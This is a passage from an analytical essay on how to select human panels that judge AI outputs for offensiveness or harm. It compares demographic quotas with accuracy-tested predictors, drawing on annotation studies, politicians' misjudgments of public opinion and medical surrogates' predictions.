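Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were the worst at predicting what other groups find offensive. Pandita and Homan (2026), summarizing the reanalysis in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, instead report that Democrats were the least cohesive with other groups, meaning that Democrats' ratings had the least in common with everyone else's.

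The two conclusions can both be true. A mismatch between Republicans' predictions and Democrats' verdicts counts against Republicans in a ranking of predictors, but it can also count against Democrats in a measure of how well each group fits with the others. On abortion, Independents predicted Democrats' verdicts almost as badly as Republicans did, so at least some of the mismatch arose because Democrats were hard to predict.

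Cohesion can also be low for reasons unrelated to prediction. If Democrats are offended by things that other people aren't, their first-person judgments will differ from everyone else's, even if they know exactly what everyone else thinks.

The calculations also differ. Suppose all seven Democrats call a comment offensive, and four of seven Republicans do. The majority verdicts match, but if a researcher pairs every Democrat with every Republican, only 57% of the pairs agree. Measures based on individual ratings can therefore make a group look isolated even when its majority verdicts match those of other groups. Pandita and Homan also report that Republicans agreed least among themselves, which would make their majority verdict harder for anyone to predict.

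Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If two groups agree on 85% of comments and each calls half of them offensive, kappa is 0.70. If each calls 90% of them offensive, the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.17. How common each verdict is depends on which ratings researchers count as offensive. In the public VOICED files, every rating above "not at all offensive" counts as offensive. *ARTICLE* (2024), which used the same ratings, also counted the second-lowest of the five categories as inoffensive, so a comment that most people found slightly offensive would be offensive under the first rule and inoffensive under the second.

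For a developer, the dispute is mostly another reason not to rely on party labels.

### Asking for percentages

More recent work improves on VOICED by asking for percentages and by polling more members of each target group. *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people answering on a group's behalf could replace direct ratings from groups that are expensive or difficult to recruit. The study used 120 online comments. At least 50 American crowdworkers from each target group said whether they personally found a comment toxic, and separate participants estimated how the group's members would judge it.

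Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) analyzed these data in *From Fallback to Frontline* and recruited another 97 people, all non-binary, some to rate comments for themselves and some to estimate a group's ratings. Estimators were asked, for example, what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and they did not see the direct ratings. A developer would give candidate overseers almost the same test. With 50 raters, the measured share for a group is typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 19 for the six or seven raters in VOICED.

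People consistently underestimated how many members of the target group would find the comments toxic. Partisans in the surveys made the opposite mistake, so a correction learned from one kind of prediction wouldn't work for the other. A panel that underestimates how many people will find something toxic is also a safety problem, because it will approve answers it should have rejected.

People made larger errors when predicting what the opposite sex would find toxic than when predicting for their own sex. The increase was greater for women predicting men's judgments than for men predicting women's. A developer therefore has to test each direction separately, because one group may predict another's judgments well even if the reverse isn't true.

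Amin and colleagues explain these errors by dividing prediction into two steps. A person first thinks of who is in the group, then judges how those people would react. An older person asked what Generation Z thinks of the word "slay" might think only of the few young people they know, then wrongly assume that those people also find the word violent. Outsiders may do badly because both steps tend to push their estimates in the same direction. If the first step makes an estimate 10 points too high and the second adds another 5, the squared error is 225, whereas squaring the two errors separately and adding them gives 125. The pattern of errors fits this account, but the experiment didn't measure the two steps separately.

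*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for similar people. Raters read posts and tried to identify the emotions that the writers had reported feeling. Raters who shared a writer's demographics found a median of 60% of those emotions, compared with 56% for other raters. The raters were judging individuals rather than predicting a group, but the four-point difference suggests that demographic similarity is a weak substitute for testing people's accuracy, even if it helps somewhat.

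Amin and colleagues also averaged the estimates of up to ten people at a time. Error fell quickly with the first few people and then leveled off, as it does when predictors share part of their error. This is direct evidence that people share error when they predict a group's judgments, as well as when they guess facts such as the number of Roman emperors. The people averaged were drawn at random from the participants, and nobody has shown whether the error would level off lower for people chosen for their past accuracy.

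Language models given the same task usually had smaller errors than individual people, but most were worse at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. That skill is close to what Cronbach called differential accuracy, and it may be the main thing a human overseer can contribute to predicting small groups' judgments.

In *Labeling in Their Shoes* (2025), labelers who had done an exercise in cognitive empathy (thinking through another person's point of view) agreed with expert consensus about 10 to 20% more than ordinary crowdworkers did, and they agreed with one another much more. Neither result shows that the exercise helped them understand a target group better. Experts can misjudge a group too, and the VOICED raters agreed strongly about Democrats but were wrong about them.

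### Scoring the individuals in VOICED

Weerasooriya et al. and Pandita et al. based their conclusions about prediction on whole groups, but the proposal depends on differences between individuals. *ARTICLE* did filter out individual raters in VOICED whose own ratings were inconsistent. Consistency shows whether someone rates carefully, but a careful rater can still be badly wrong about other people's judgments.

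Researchers could use the public files to score how accurately each rater predicts other groups' judgments. The files include each rater's anonymous identifier and politics, the batch and topic of each comment, the rater's own judgment and their predictions for the other two groups. For example, a researcher could compare a Democrat's 30 predictions about Republicans in a batch with the share of Republican raters who found each comment offensive. Batches differ in difficulty, so the fairest comparisons would be between people who rated the same batch.

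The researcher could then check whether people who did well on half of the comments also did well on the other half. If they didn't, the differences between raters were mostly luck. The researcher could also check whether Democrats who predicted Republicans well also predicted Independents well. The psychology experiments did not provide that correlation, but VOICED could provide it for political groups.

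The data might also allow a small test of transfer between topics. With 20 ratings for each comment and about 750 raters, the average person rated around 60 comments, or two batches. If some people rated both general comments and comments about abortion, researchers could check whether their accuracy on one predicted their accuracy on the other. The raters' own judgments would help show who was only projecting their opinions onto other groups, and the recorded time for each batch would help identify people who rushed.

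These scores would be too noisy for choosing overseers. Suppose raters' true accuracy averages 65%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Over 30 comments, luck adds a standard deviation of about 9 points, so scores on two batches would correlate at only about 0.25. The ten raters with the highest scores would mostly be lucky ones. But a few hundred raters with two batches each would be enough to detect a correlation of that size, and so to test whether raters have stable differences in skill.

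The raters' low pay is another reason for caution, since some may have put little thought into their predictions. A stable difference between raters might partly reflect effort rather than understanding, whereas candidates competing for a seat on a panel would probably all try hard. All the raters were American and all the items were YouTube comments, so a good result would be weak evidence about other countries or about judging what AI agents do.

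Pandita and Homan plan to model individual raters, but their aim is to work out how many ratings a reliable evaluation needs. VOICED's access terms allow only non-commercial use, so a university group is better placed than an AI company to run the analysis.

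## Annotation studies of panels built by demographic quota

A quota panel doesn't depend on anyone predicting a group's judgments. This is an advantage if the group judges material differently from outsiders and its few members on the panel judge it much as the rest of the group would. Annotation studies give fairly good evidence that groups differ on average, but they also show that members of the same group often disagree with one another nearly as much as with outsiders.

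### Outsiders' opinions of harm to a group

*ModelCitizens* recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 machine-written posts about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. Each post got six ratings, three from members of the group it was about and three from outsiders. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A developer who relied on outsiders would therefore let through some posts that Asian people find toxic and block some that the other three groups don't.

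Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts, though chance alone could produce much of that disagreement. Suppose 75% of members and 75% of outsiders would call a post toxic, and each panel decides by majority. Three random members and three random outsiders would still reach different verdicts 26% of the time. The direction of the differences is better evidence of a real difference between members and outsiders, since chance wouldn't make outsiders consistently stricter about some groups and more lenient about others.

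The study shows that outsiders' opinions are a poor substitute for members' opinions, but it doesn't show that outsiders predict members' opinions badly. The rating form asked for the rater's own opinion of how toxic, offensive or harmful a comment was to, for example, the LGBTQ+ community, not how members of that community would rate it. A straight rater might know that most LGBTQ+ people wouldn't find a joke harmful and still think that it harms them. When Amin and colleagues did ask for predictions, people underestimated how many members of a group would find a comment toxic, whereas most of the disagreements in ModelCitizens came from outsiders seeing harm that members didn't.

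The researchers also trained the same small language model on different sets of ratings and tested it on 669 new posts. It matched members' verdicts on 72.3% of the posts after training on outsiders' ratings, 75.2% after training on members' ratings, and 74.9% after training on the majority verdicts of the two groups combined. The last two figures differ by only two posts, so a panel that is half members may be about as useful for training as one made up entirely of members. However, an ordinary population quota would give most of these groups far less than half the panel.

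### Images that one group flags and others pass

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a much more carefully balanced panel. Their dataset, DIVE, has harm ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The 637 raters fall into 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each image has about 32 ratings, roughly one from each group.

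The researchers used these ratings to simulate small safety reviews. For each image, they drew five ratings at random from one group, such as South Asian raters, and five from everyone else. They then checked whether the image was unsafe by the group's average rating but safe by everyone else's. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that met this condition at least half the time.

Of the 450 images selected for possible bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that everyone else passed. White raters passed 17 that everyone else flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each of the three categories (bias, violence and sexually explicit content).

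"Everyone else" here means the average of a mixed pool. An image that South Asian raters flagged could count as passed by everyone else even if Black raters also disliked it, as long as other groups' scores pulled the average down. Only about six people of each ethnicity rated each image, so drawing five of their ratings 100 times mostly reuses the same people. The repetitions can't show whether six other South Asian raters would have flagged the same images. Six people picked at random would also sometimes disagree with everyone else, and Rastogi and colleagues don't report how often.

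The averages over all the images are more reliable. When asked how harmful they personally found each image, on a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters gave an average score of 1.20 and White raters 0.77. The raters also said how harmful other people would find it, and on that question the groups differed less. The chance that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater fell from 57% to 53%, where 50% would mean no difference, and the chance that a woman gave a higher score than a man fell from 55% to 52%. If a developer recruits a balanced panel and then asks it what people in general would think, the developer will lose some of the differences the panel was recruited to capture.

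DIVE also includes verdicts from reviewers trained in safety policy, who passed many of the biased images that the balanced panel found harmful. These reviewers would probably miss less on an ordinary set of images, because the researchers deliberately chose images for DIVE that divided the reviewers or that only the submitter considered unsafe.

### How much of the disagreement demographics explain

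Two groups can have different averages even when most of the disagreement is within each group. Suppose five women score a chatbot's answer for harm at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five men score it at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The women's average is one point higher, but in 6 of the 25 pairs of a man and a woman, the man gives the higher score. The squared distances of all ten scores from the overall average of 2.5 add up to 22.5. The difference between the men's and women's averages accounts for 2.5 of that, or 11%, and disagreement within the two groups accounts for the other 89%.

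Real gaps are usually smaller than the one in this example. If DIVE's scores followed bell curves, the difference between Black and White raters would account for less than 2% of the variation in their scores, though some of the remaining variation comes from differences between images. Measures of agreement also show mostly small gaps. On a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance, Black raters agreed with one another at 0.26 and with other raters at 0.23, while men agreed at 0.24 both with one another and with other raters. Young Black raters were the most cohesive group, at 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with others. East Asian raters aged 44 and over agreed less with one another, at 0.19, than with everyone else, at 0.23.

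*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), an influential earlier study, may have given too much weight to race and age. In its public dataset, POPQUORN, 262 Americans, matched to the population on sex, age and race, each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Black participants' ratings were 0.18 points higher than Asian participants' and 0.29 higher than White participants'. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group's. Men's and women's ratings differed by only 0.02 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

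The analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some raters being harsher than others. One harsh rater therefore influenced the results almost as much as 50 separate people who had each been harsh once. If raters of the same race differ in harshness with a standard deviation of half a point, and the sample has 35 Black and 15 Asian raters, the choice of raters alone would give the gap between the two groups a standard error of about 0.15 points, compared with the 0.045 that Pei and Jurgens reported.

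*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed the same ratings with a separate baseline for each rater. No overall effect of race, age or gender remained, but hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and men and women responded differently to comments that named particular people. The method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so a modest racial gap could exist without showing up among 262 people.

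In the same paper, Maurer and colleagues also took a larger dataset with 4,309 raters from several countries and split the raters at random into halves with similar demographics, much like filling the same quotas twice. Both halves had rated the same comments, but only about half of the effects they detected appeared in both. Two equally balanced panels could therefore lead a developer to different conclusions about which groups object to what.

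In another of their datasets, age had no overall effect on hate-speech ratings, but older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives and higher ratings among strong liberals. Quotas that cover each trait separately can miss this division, because a panel with the right number of older people and the right number of conservatives could still have hardly any older conservatives.

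### Why a group average says little about a person

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that an individual thinks as their group does on average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information helps a model predict individual raters' judgments. They trained a model on toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans, with a separate component for each person that learned from that person's past ratings. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also shuffled people into groups at random.

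The model predicted ratings no better with real groups than with random ones. In predicting women's ratings, for example, it scored 62.3 out of 100 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. Once the model had a person's own ratings, adding their group didn't improve its predictions. Groups may still be informative about someone whose ratings nobody has seen, and Orlikowski and colleagues note that a group's average can serve as a starting guess.

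Later studies had similar results. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that training large language models on raters' gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, while training on each rater's own ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites Deng and colleagues' analysis of eight datasets, which found that age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between raters.

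How much demographics explain also depends on the material. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, they matter more for socially charged tasks such as rating toxicity than for tasks such as judging how similar two words are. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, after adjustment for each person's baseline. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, but Black participants rated the responses 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Pei and Jurgens had found no such gap between men and women on general Reddit comments. A developer should therefore choose quota categories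 to suit the subject, because a panel balanced by sex may be valuable for questions about gender and make little difference elsewhere.

A group difference that explains very little of the variation in individual verdicts can still matter a lot for a decision. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another object to an answer. Group membership explains just 1% of the variation, but only one group has a majority that accepts the answer, so a rule that requires majority approval in every group would reject it. This difference is hard to detect with a quota panel, because distinguishing 45% from 55% with any confidence takes about 200 members of each group.

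### How quotas enter training

A balanced panel affects an AI system only if the developer's training method preserves its balance. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, either keeping every rating or replacing the ratings of each response with a majority vote. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity about 53% more. The choice of raters also mattered, as models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. But a developer who recruits every group and then takes a majority vote may discard much of what the minority contributed.

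Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to avoid this. As Orlikowski and colleagues describe it, a model learns from each rater's past ratings and demographics to predict how that person would score a new comment. The user then assembles a jury of these simulated raters and combines their predicted scores. This lets a developer see how changing the jury's membership affects the combined score without recruiting new raters. Because the jurors' scores are predictions, a jury with the right demographics can still be wrong about the group it is meant to represent.

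A simpler remedy is to give underrepresented groups more weight, as pollsters do. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, calculate each rater's weight as

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the raters

Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, but six people of type A and three of type B rate a post. The weights are 0.75 for each type A rating and 1.5 for each type B rating. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the developer copies each type B rating once.

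Eckman and colleagues tested this on simulated raters of two types, with type B more likely to find tweets offensive. Without the correction, the trained model's probabilities differed from the true share of people who would call a tweet offensive, and the gap grew as the two types became more different. The corrected model did about as well as one trained on a balanced panel. The yes-or-no predictions were nearly the same with or without the correction, and the correction didn't help overall with hate speech, which few raters had reported.

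Copying ratings changes the balance but adds no information. In the example, the twelve ratings after copying are only as precise as eight ratings from a balanced panel, and everything the developer knows about type B still comes from three people. If those three are unusual for their group, the correction counts their unusual ratings twice. This problem couldn't appear in the simulation, which drew its type B raters at random from all of type B.

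### Choosing the panel by lottery

The sortition method of Sana and colleagues selects people instead of reweighting everyone. They applied it to PRISM, a public collection of chatbot preferences from raters in many countries, in these steps:

1. Set quotas from American population figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each allows a tenth either way, so a group that makes up 20% of adults gets 18 to 22% of the seats.
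2. From the 1,394 available raters, find panels of 145 that satisfy all the quotas.
3. Set the odds of a lottery over those panels so that the least likely person has the best possible chance of a seat, then do the same for the next least likely, and so on. People with identical quota traits get equal chances.
4. Draw one panel and train the model only on its members' preferences, with each member counting equally.

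They also tried a "soft" version, which keeps all 1,394 raters and weights each by their chance of being drawn. The other comparison models were one trained on every rater, one trained on a subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of Americans, and one with no preference training.

Sana and colleagues judged the models against 75 principles for AI behavior that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and repeatedly ranked the five models' answers. The scores below are for the largest models tested, and each is the average number of rivals, out of four, that the model beat.

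| Whose preferences trained the model | Raters | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative American subset | 230 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 1.93 |
| Nobody's | 0 | 1.49 |

This measure inherently favors representative panels. The Americans who wrote the principles were chosen to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, so a panel with American demographics should have an advantage over a pool of international volunteers. That is reasonable if the developer wants to satisfy the American public as a whole. But the principles came from everyone's votes combined, so a high score doesn't show that a panel represents any particular group, such as evangelical Christians.

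Representativeness doesn't explain the top result very well, either. Only 56 of the 145 people on the winning panel were in the United States, yet the panel's model beat the one trained on the American subset. The soft version is also mathematically equivalent to averaging the training objective over every panel the lottery could have drawn. If matching the population explained the result, the soft version should have done about as well as a typical drawn panel, but it did much worse than the winning panel.

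The result may come from a lucky choice of panel or from training on fewer people. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model trained on each preference about ten times as often as the model trained on everyone. Sana and colleagues checked this by shortening the panel model's training, and the models still ranked in the same order, though the gaps between them shrank. A better check would be to train a model on 145 raters picked at random, which they don't report doing.

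Comparing the soft version with unweighted training is fairer, because both use the same people and preferences. The soft version won 52% of the time. Part of that small advantage may come from giving each rater a fixed total weight, which stops people who rated more answers from having more influence.

### Which faults an accuracy test could repair

An accuracy test would help most when a group has too few members on the panel, because neither weighting nor a lottery can make three people a good sample of their group. Good predictors who know enough about the group could still estimate its judgments more accurately than those three.

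The test could also show when panel members don't represent their group. In ModelCitizens, 90% of the Jewish raters were men and 97% of the Black raters were Christian. A developer could fill its quota of Black raters and still get almost no judgments from Black people who aren't religious. Comparing the panel's predictions with a random poll of the group would reveal any bias this caused. But if the poll recruits through the same crowdwork platform, it will miss the same people, and the test will favor candidates who understand the platform's users. The mixed design, which uses the test to choose among a group's own members, could also help.

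Poorly chosen categories are harder to fix. If a developer polls people by age and by politics but never by both together, nobody's score will depend on understanding older conservatives. A quota panel has a slight advantage here, because an older conservative who happens to get a seat can object even if nobody thought to ask about that group. DIVE's raters left 5,372 written comments, and some of them explained harms that the form didn't list, which a developer wouldn't learn about from a predictor who supplies only percentages.

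Accuracy also wouldn't settle disagreements between groups, or satisfy people who think that group members are entitled to take part.

Researchers could compare the two kinds of panel with a modest change to DIVE. They could ask what percentage of South Asian raters, for example, would call an image harmful, instead of how harmful other people would find it. They would also need many more than six South Asian raters per image. They could then set aside five of those raters as a quota panel, choose five people who had predicted well on earlier images, and see which group came closer to the verdict of the remaining South Asian raters.

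## Politicians, medical surrogates and Community Notes raters as predictors

Politicians, relatives who decide for unconscious patients, and the volunteers who rate fact-checks on the social network X already do a version of the job that the proposal would give to tested predictors. Paid annotators lose little if they misjudge another group, but a politician who misreads voters can lose an election, and a relative who misreads a patient's wishes can commit the patient to treatment they would have refused.

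Parties and voters choose politicians for many reasons, patients or the law choose medical surrogates, and X promotes Community Notes volunteers whose ratings match the final results of its own algorithm. None of these methods tests how accurately a person predicts the judgments of a named group. If these people predict badly, that counts against the methods used to choose them, but it doesn't refute the proposal to choose AI overseers for their accuracy.

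### What American politicians think their districts want

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 survey responses from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. Each politician estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." For the 2014 estimates, the researchers calculated the actual percentages from a survey of 56,200 Americans matched to their districts.

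The table gives the 2014 results. The last two columns show by how many points each party's politicians overestimated their districts' conservatism.

| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate | Democrats' overestimate | Republicans' overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | 32 | 42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | 13 | 26 |
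| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | 2 | 15 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | 6 | 15 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | 6 | 13 |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | 8 | 18 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | −3 | 13 |

People tend to pull uncertain percentages toward 50%, which could explain the last two rows but not the first five. On background checks, this would turn 84% into something like 67%, but the estimate was 48%. On legal status for immigrants, the politicians' average estimate was further from 50% than the true figure.

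Broockman and Skovron found that politicians' estimates of support for a policy rose almost linearly with actual support in their districts. Most of the error was in the overall level of the estimates, which Cronbach would have called elevation. A single correction would not fix this, because the size of the error depended heavily on the issue. Across the seven policies, politicians overestimated conservatism by about 13.5 points on average. Correcting every estimate by that amount would still leave them underestimating support for background checks by 22 points, and would make them overestimate opposition to the birth control exemptions by 10 points, an error in the liberal direction.

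The survey of the public, rather than the politicians, might have been wrong. The researchers checked this in the few districts where both parties' candidates had responded. Republicans there underestimated support for same-sex marriage by 10 points, while Democrats' estimates were about right. They were describing the same people, so they couldn't both be correct. On background checks, both parties' candidates were far below the survey's figure, so the check doesn't rule out a polling error on that issue, though the error would have to be very large.

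### Politicians compared with ordinary citizens

American politicians' errors would matter less to the proposal if everyone else's were much larger, since politicians would then be an example of successful selection. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, in *Inaccurate Politicians*, made this comparison in Belgium, Canada and Germany. They interviewed 866 national and regional politicians face to face in those countries and Switzerland, in 2018 and 2019. Politicians estimated public support for eight current policy proposals, and 6,653 citizens made the same estimates. (The Swiss politicians estimated only their own party's voters.)

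The politicians were off by an average of 17.6 points and the citizens by 20.9. Politicians misjudged which side the majority took on an average of 2.3 of the eight proposals, and citizens on 2.7. At least 60% of the public took one side on the proposals behind 70% of the politicians' mistakes about the majority, so most of those mistakes weren't about closely divided proposals.

Random guessing would have been off by 29 to 32 points, depending on the country, but that is a very low bar. Always answering 50% is a better comparison, and its error follows from the figures for random guessing. If the true share is q, a guess picked at random between 0 and 1 has an expected error of

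1/4 + (q − 1/2)²

Despite years of campaigning and talking to voters, politicians were only a little more accurate than someone who knew nothing about the issues and always answered 50%. In Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, random guessing had an average error of 0.286. This implies that the squared distance of the true shares from 50% averaged about 0.036, so always answering 50% would have been off by at most 19 points on average. Walloon politicians were off by 15.8 points. In Germany, always answering 50% would have been off by at most 26 points, and politicians were off by 20.3.

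When politicians estimated support among their own party's voters, they were off by about 20 points on average, so they were not specialists who knew their own supporters well and the general public less well. Walgrave and colleagues suggest that politicians may think their voters are more united than they really are, which fits Dias and colleagues' finding that people underestimate how much views vary within a party.

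In the same data, politicians who were more accurate about the general public also tended to be more accurate about their own party's voters, with a correlation of 0.36 between their average errors for the two groups. Studies rarely measure whether accuracy about one group carries over to another.

These results give a rough idea of how much selection could reduce error. About 10% of politicians had an average error below 10 points. If their errors followed a bell curve, the standard deviation was about 6 points. The best ten of 60 politicians at predicting the general public would be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average at that task. With a correlation of 0.36 between the two tasks, they would be about 0.54 standard deviations better than average at predicting their own voters. That would reduce the error by about 3 points, from 20 to 17.

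The true benefit could be smaller or larger. Both sets of estimates covered the same proposals, and a party's voters are part of the public, so someone who knew that a proposal was popular would do well on both. Accuracy in predicting two unrelated groups on different topics would probably correlate less. But a test with more than eight items should raise the correlation.

Some politicians did far better than average, and the most accurate was off by only 5 points, but their colleagues couldn't tell who they were. Walgrave, Sevenans and colleagues (2025), in *Do Political Leaders Understand Public Opinion Better than Backbenchers?*, used the same interviews, in which 643 politicians had named the colleague they thought best at judging what the public wants. More than half of the nominations went to current or former ministers, party leaders and parliamentary group leaders, and one politician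 received 32. Politicians with more nominations were no more accurate. Leaders and long-serving politicians weren't meaningfully more accurate either. The largest advantage for leaders was about one point, and only on one of the measures. A developer who chose a panel by reputation or experience would probably get average predictors.

### Why electoral incentives haven't removed the errors

Politicians' errors were nearly as large in competitive districts, where misreading voters should be more likely to lose them an election. In American districts where Barack Obama had won between 45% and 55% of the vote in 2012, politicians underestimated support for background checks by 32 points and for an assault rifle ban by 22. Broockman and Skovron found that politicians in competitive districts were slightly more accurate overall, but the gap between the parties was ten times the effect of a one-standard-deviation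 increase in competitiveness.

Elections give politicians poor feedback on their predictions. A politician gets one result every few years, and it reflects the candidates, the economy and the national parties as well as dozens of issues. A politician can misjudge public opinion on background checks by 36 points for a whole career and keep winning. Panel members would learn much more about their mistakes if the developer scored them against a poll on every item. Most of the American politicians had not commissioned any polls, though those who reported more polls weren't significantly more accurate.

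Politicians also hear from an unrepresentative part of the public. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member. The imbalance was greatest in districts with a Republican member, where Republicans were half the population but 62% of those who made contact.

This probably explains only part of the error. Suppose 80% of Republicans and 20% of everyone else in such a district hold a conservative view, so that the true share is 50%. A member who took the people who made contact as typical would estimate 57%. That 7-point error is about the size of the average error on same-sex marriage, but far less than the 36 points on background checks. The imbalance in who makes contact may be much larger on guns, because gun owners who belong to the National Rifle Association are nearly four times as likely as people who own no gun to have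 contacted an official about gun policy. Broockman and Skovron call the evidence tentative, partly because nobody had comparable data on who contacts state legislators.

The explanation has less support outside the United States. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the 866 interviews and found that 81% of politicians there also overestimated the public's conservatism on average, from 64% in Wallonia to 92% in Canada. Yet citizens with conservative opinions were generally no more likely to have contacted a politician, except on pensions. Left-wing politicians made the error too, and right-wing politicians didn't consistently make it more. The main exception to the error was on immigration, where politicians in Canada and Germany thought the public was more liberal than it was.

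The lean is clearly a shared error, and adding members from other parties to a panel would reduce it less than one might expect.

Politicians also misjudge public opinion because they project their own opinions onto it. *Projection in Politicians' Perceptions of Public Opinion* (Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues, 2023) found that politicians assume the public shares their opinions, and that in at least three of the four countries they did this at least as much as citizens did. Projection alone would make left-wing politicians overestimate how liberal the public is, so it can't explain why politicians on both sides overestimate how conservative it is. It could explain why American Republicans overestimate conservatism more, because projection adds to the error they share with Democrats.

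Part of the error comes from how researchers ask the question, as it does with ordinary partisans. In 2024, 788 Canadian municipal politicians estimated their average constituent's position on a left-right scale, and also placed tokens to represent all their constituents, as in Dias and colleagues' study. Their single-number estimates were 0.67 points too far to the right, while the error with tokens was 0.19. Politicians who did the token task first then gave better single numbers, which suggests that much of the benefit came from thinking harder. They tended to place the first tokens near their own position, so a quick answer may mostly describe the constituents who resemble the politician. Both the test for selecting overseers and the job itself should probably use tokens or something similar.

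High stakes could make predictions more accurate if the predictor notices them. *Politicians are better at estimating public opinion* (Butler, Walgrave and colleagues, 2024) found that politicians more often identified the majority's side on issues they thought voters cared about. They did not clearly or consistently do better on issues voters actually cared about. The cause is uncertain, since a politician who has heard a lot about an issue may both know the public's opinion and assume that the issue matters. But the finding gives reason to worry that panel members judging something new, such as an AI agent that moves a patient's money, may not realize that a group cares about it until after it has gone wrong.

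Giving politicians accurate information about their constituents' opinions has had mixed results. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of those opinions. Only 11% opened it in one experiment and 2.3% in the other, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards. In an earlier experiment in New Mexico, legislators who received a poll of their district voted more in line with it. A developer can require panel members to read the polls, but that wouldn't ensure that their predictions become more accurate.

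### Relatives who predict a patient's choices

When a patient can't communicate, doctors usually ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. Medical ethicists call this substituted judgment. The relative has to predict the judgment of one person instead of a group.

*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. People said whether they would want a treatment in a hypothetical situation, such as a ventilator after a severe stroke, and their surrogates predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, across 19,526 comparisons from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs.

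Surrogates whom the patient had chosen, or who had already discussed treatment with the patient, were no more accurate than others. A randomized trial of 401 older patients and their chosen surrogates, *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001), supports the finding about discussion. Some patients wrote down their wishes in an advance directive, and some of those also discussed them with the surrogate. Neither step significantly improved the surrogates' predictions.

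These results suggest that closeness does not ensure accuracy, since most surrogates were spouses or adult children who had known the patient for decades. One reason for their errors is projection. Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, found that surrogates' predictions resembled their own wishes more than the patients'.

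Still, 68% is not directly comparable with an oversight panel's accuracy, because surrogates predict the choices of individual patients and the panel would predict the judgments of a group. Suppose 70% of patients would want a ventilator in some situation. Someone who knows this figure exactly has predicted the group perfectly, but will be right about only 70% of individual patients if they guess that each one wants a ventilator. A surrogate could therefore score 68% by knowing the group very well, even with little knowledge of the patient. Patients also change their minds, which limits how accurately anyone can predict their choices.

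The studies also lacked the stakes of a real surrogate decision. Researchers need the patient's own answer to check a prediction, so they have to ask people well enough to give one. A relative at a real bedside has more reason to think carefully, but may also be exhausted, frightened or unwilling to let the patient go. If the patient never recovers, nobody can check the relative's prediction. This problem is milder for an oversight panel because the developer can poll the target group afterwards, as long as it remembers to and the group has an opinion by then.

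### Replacing or assisting relatives with statistics

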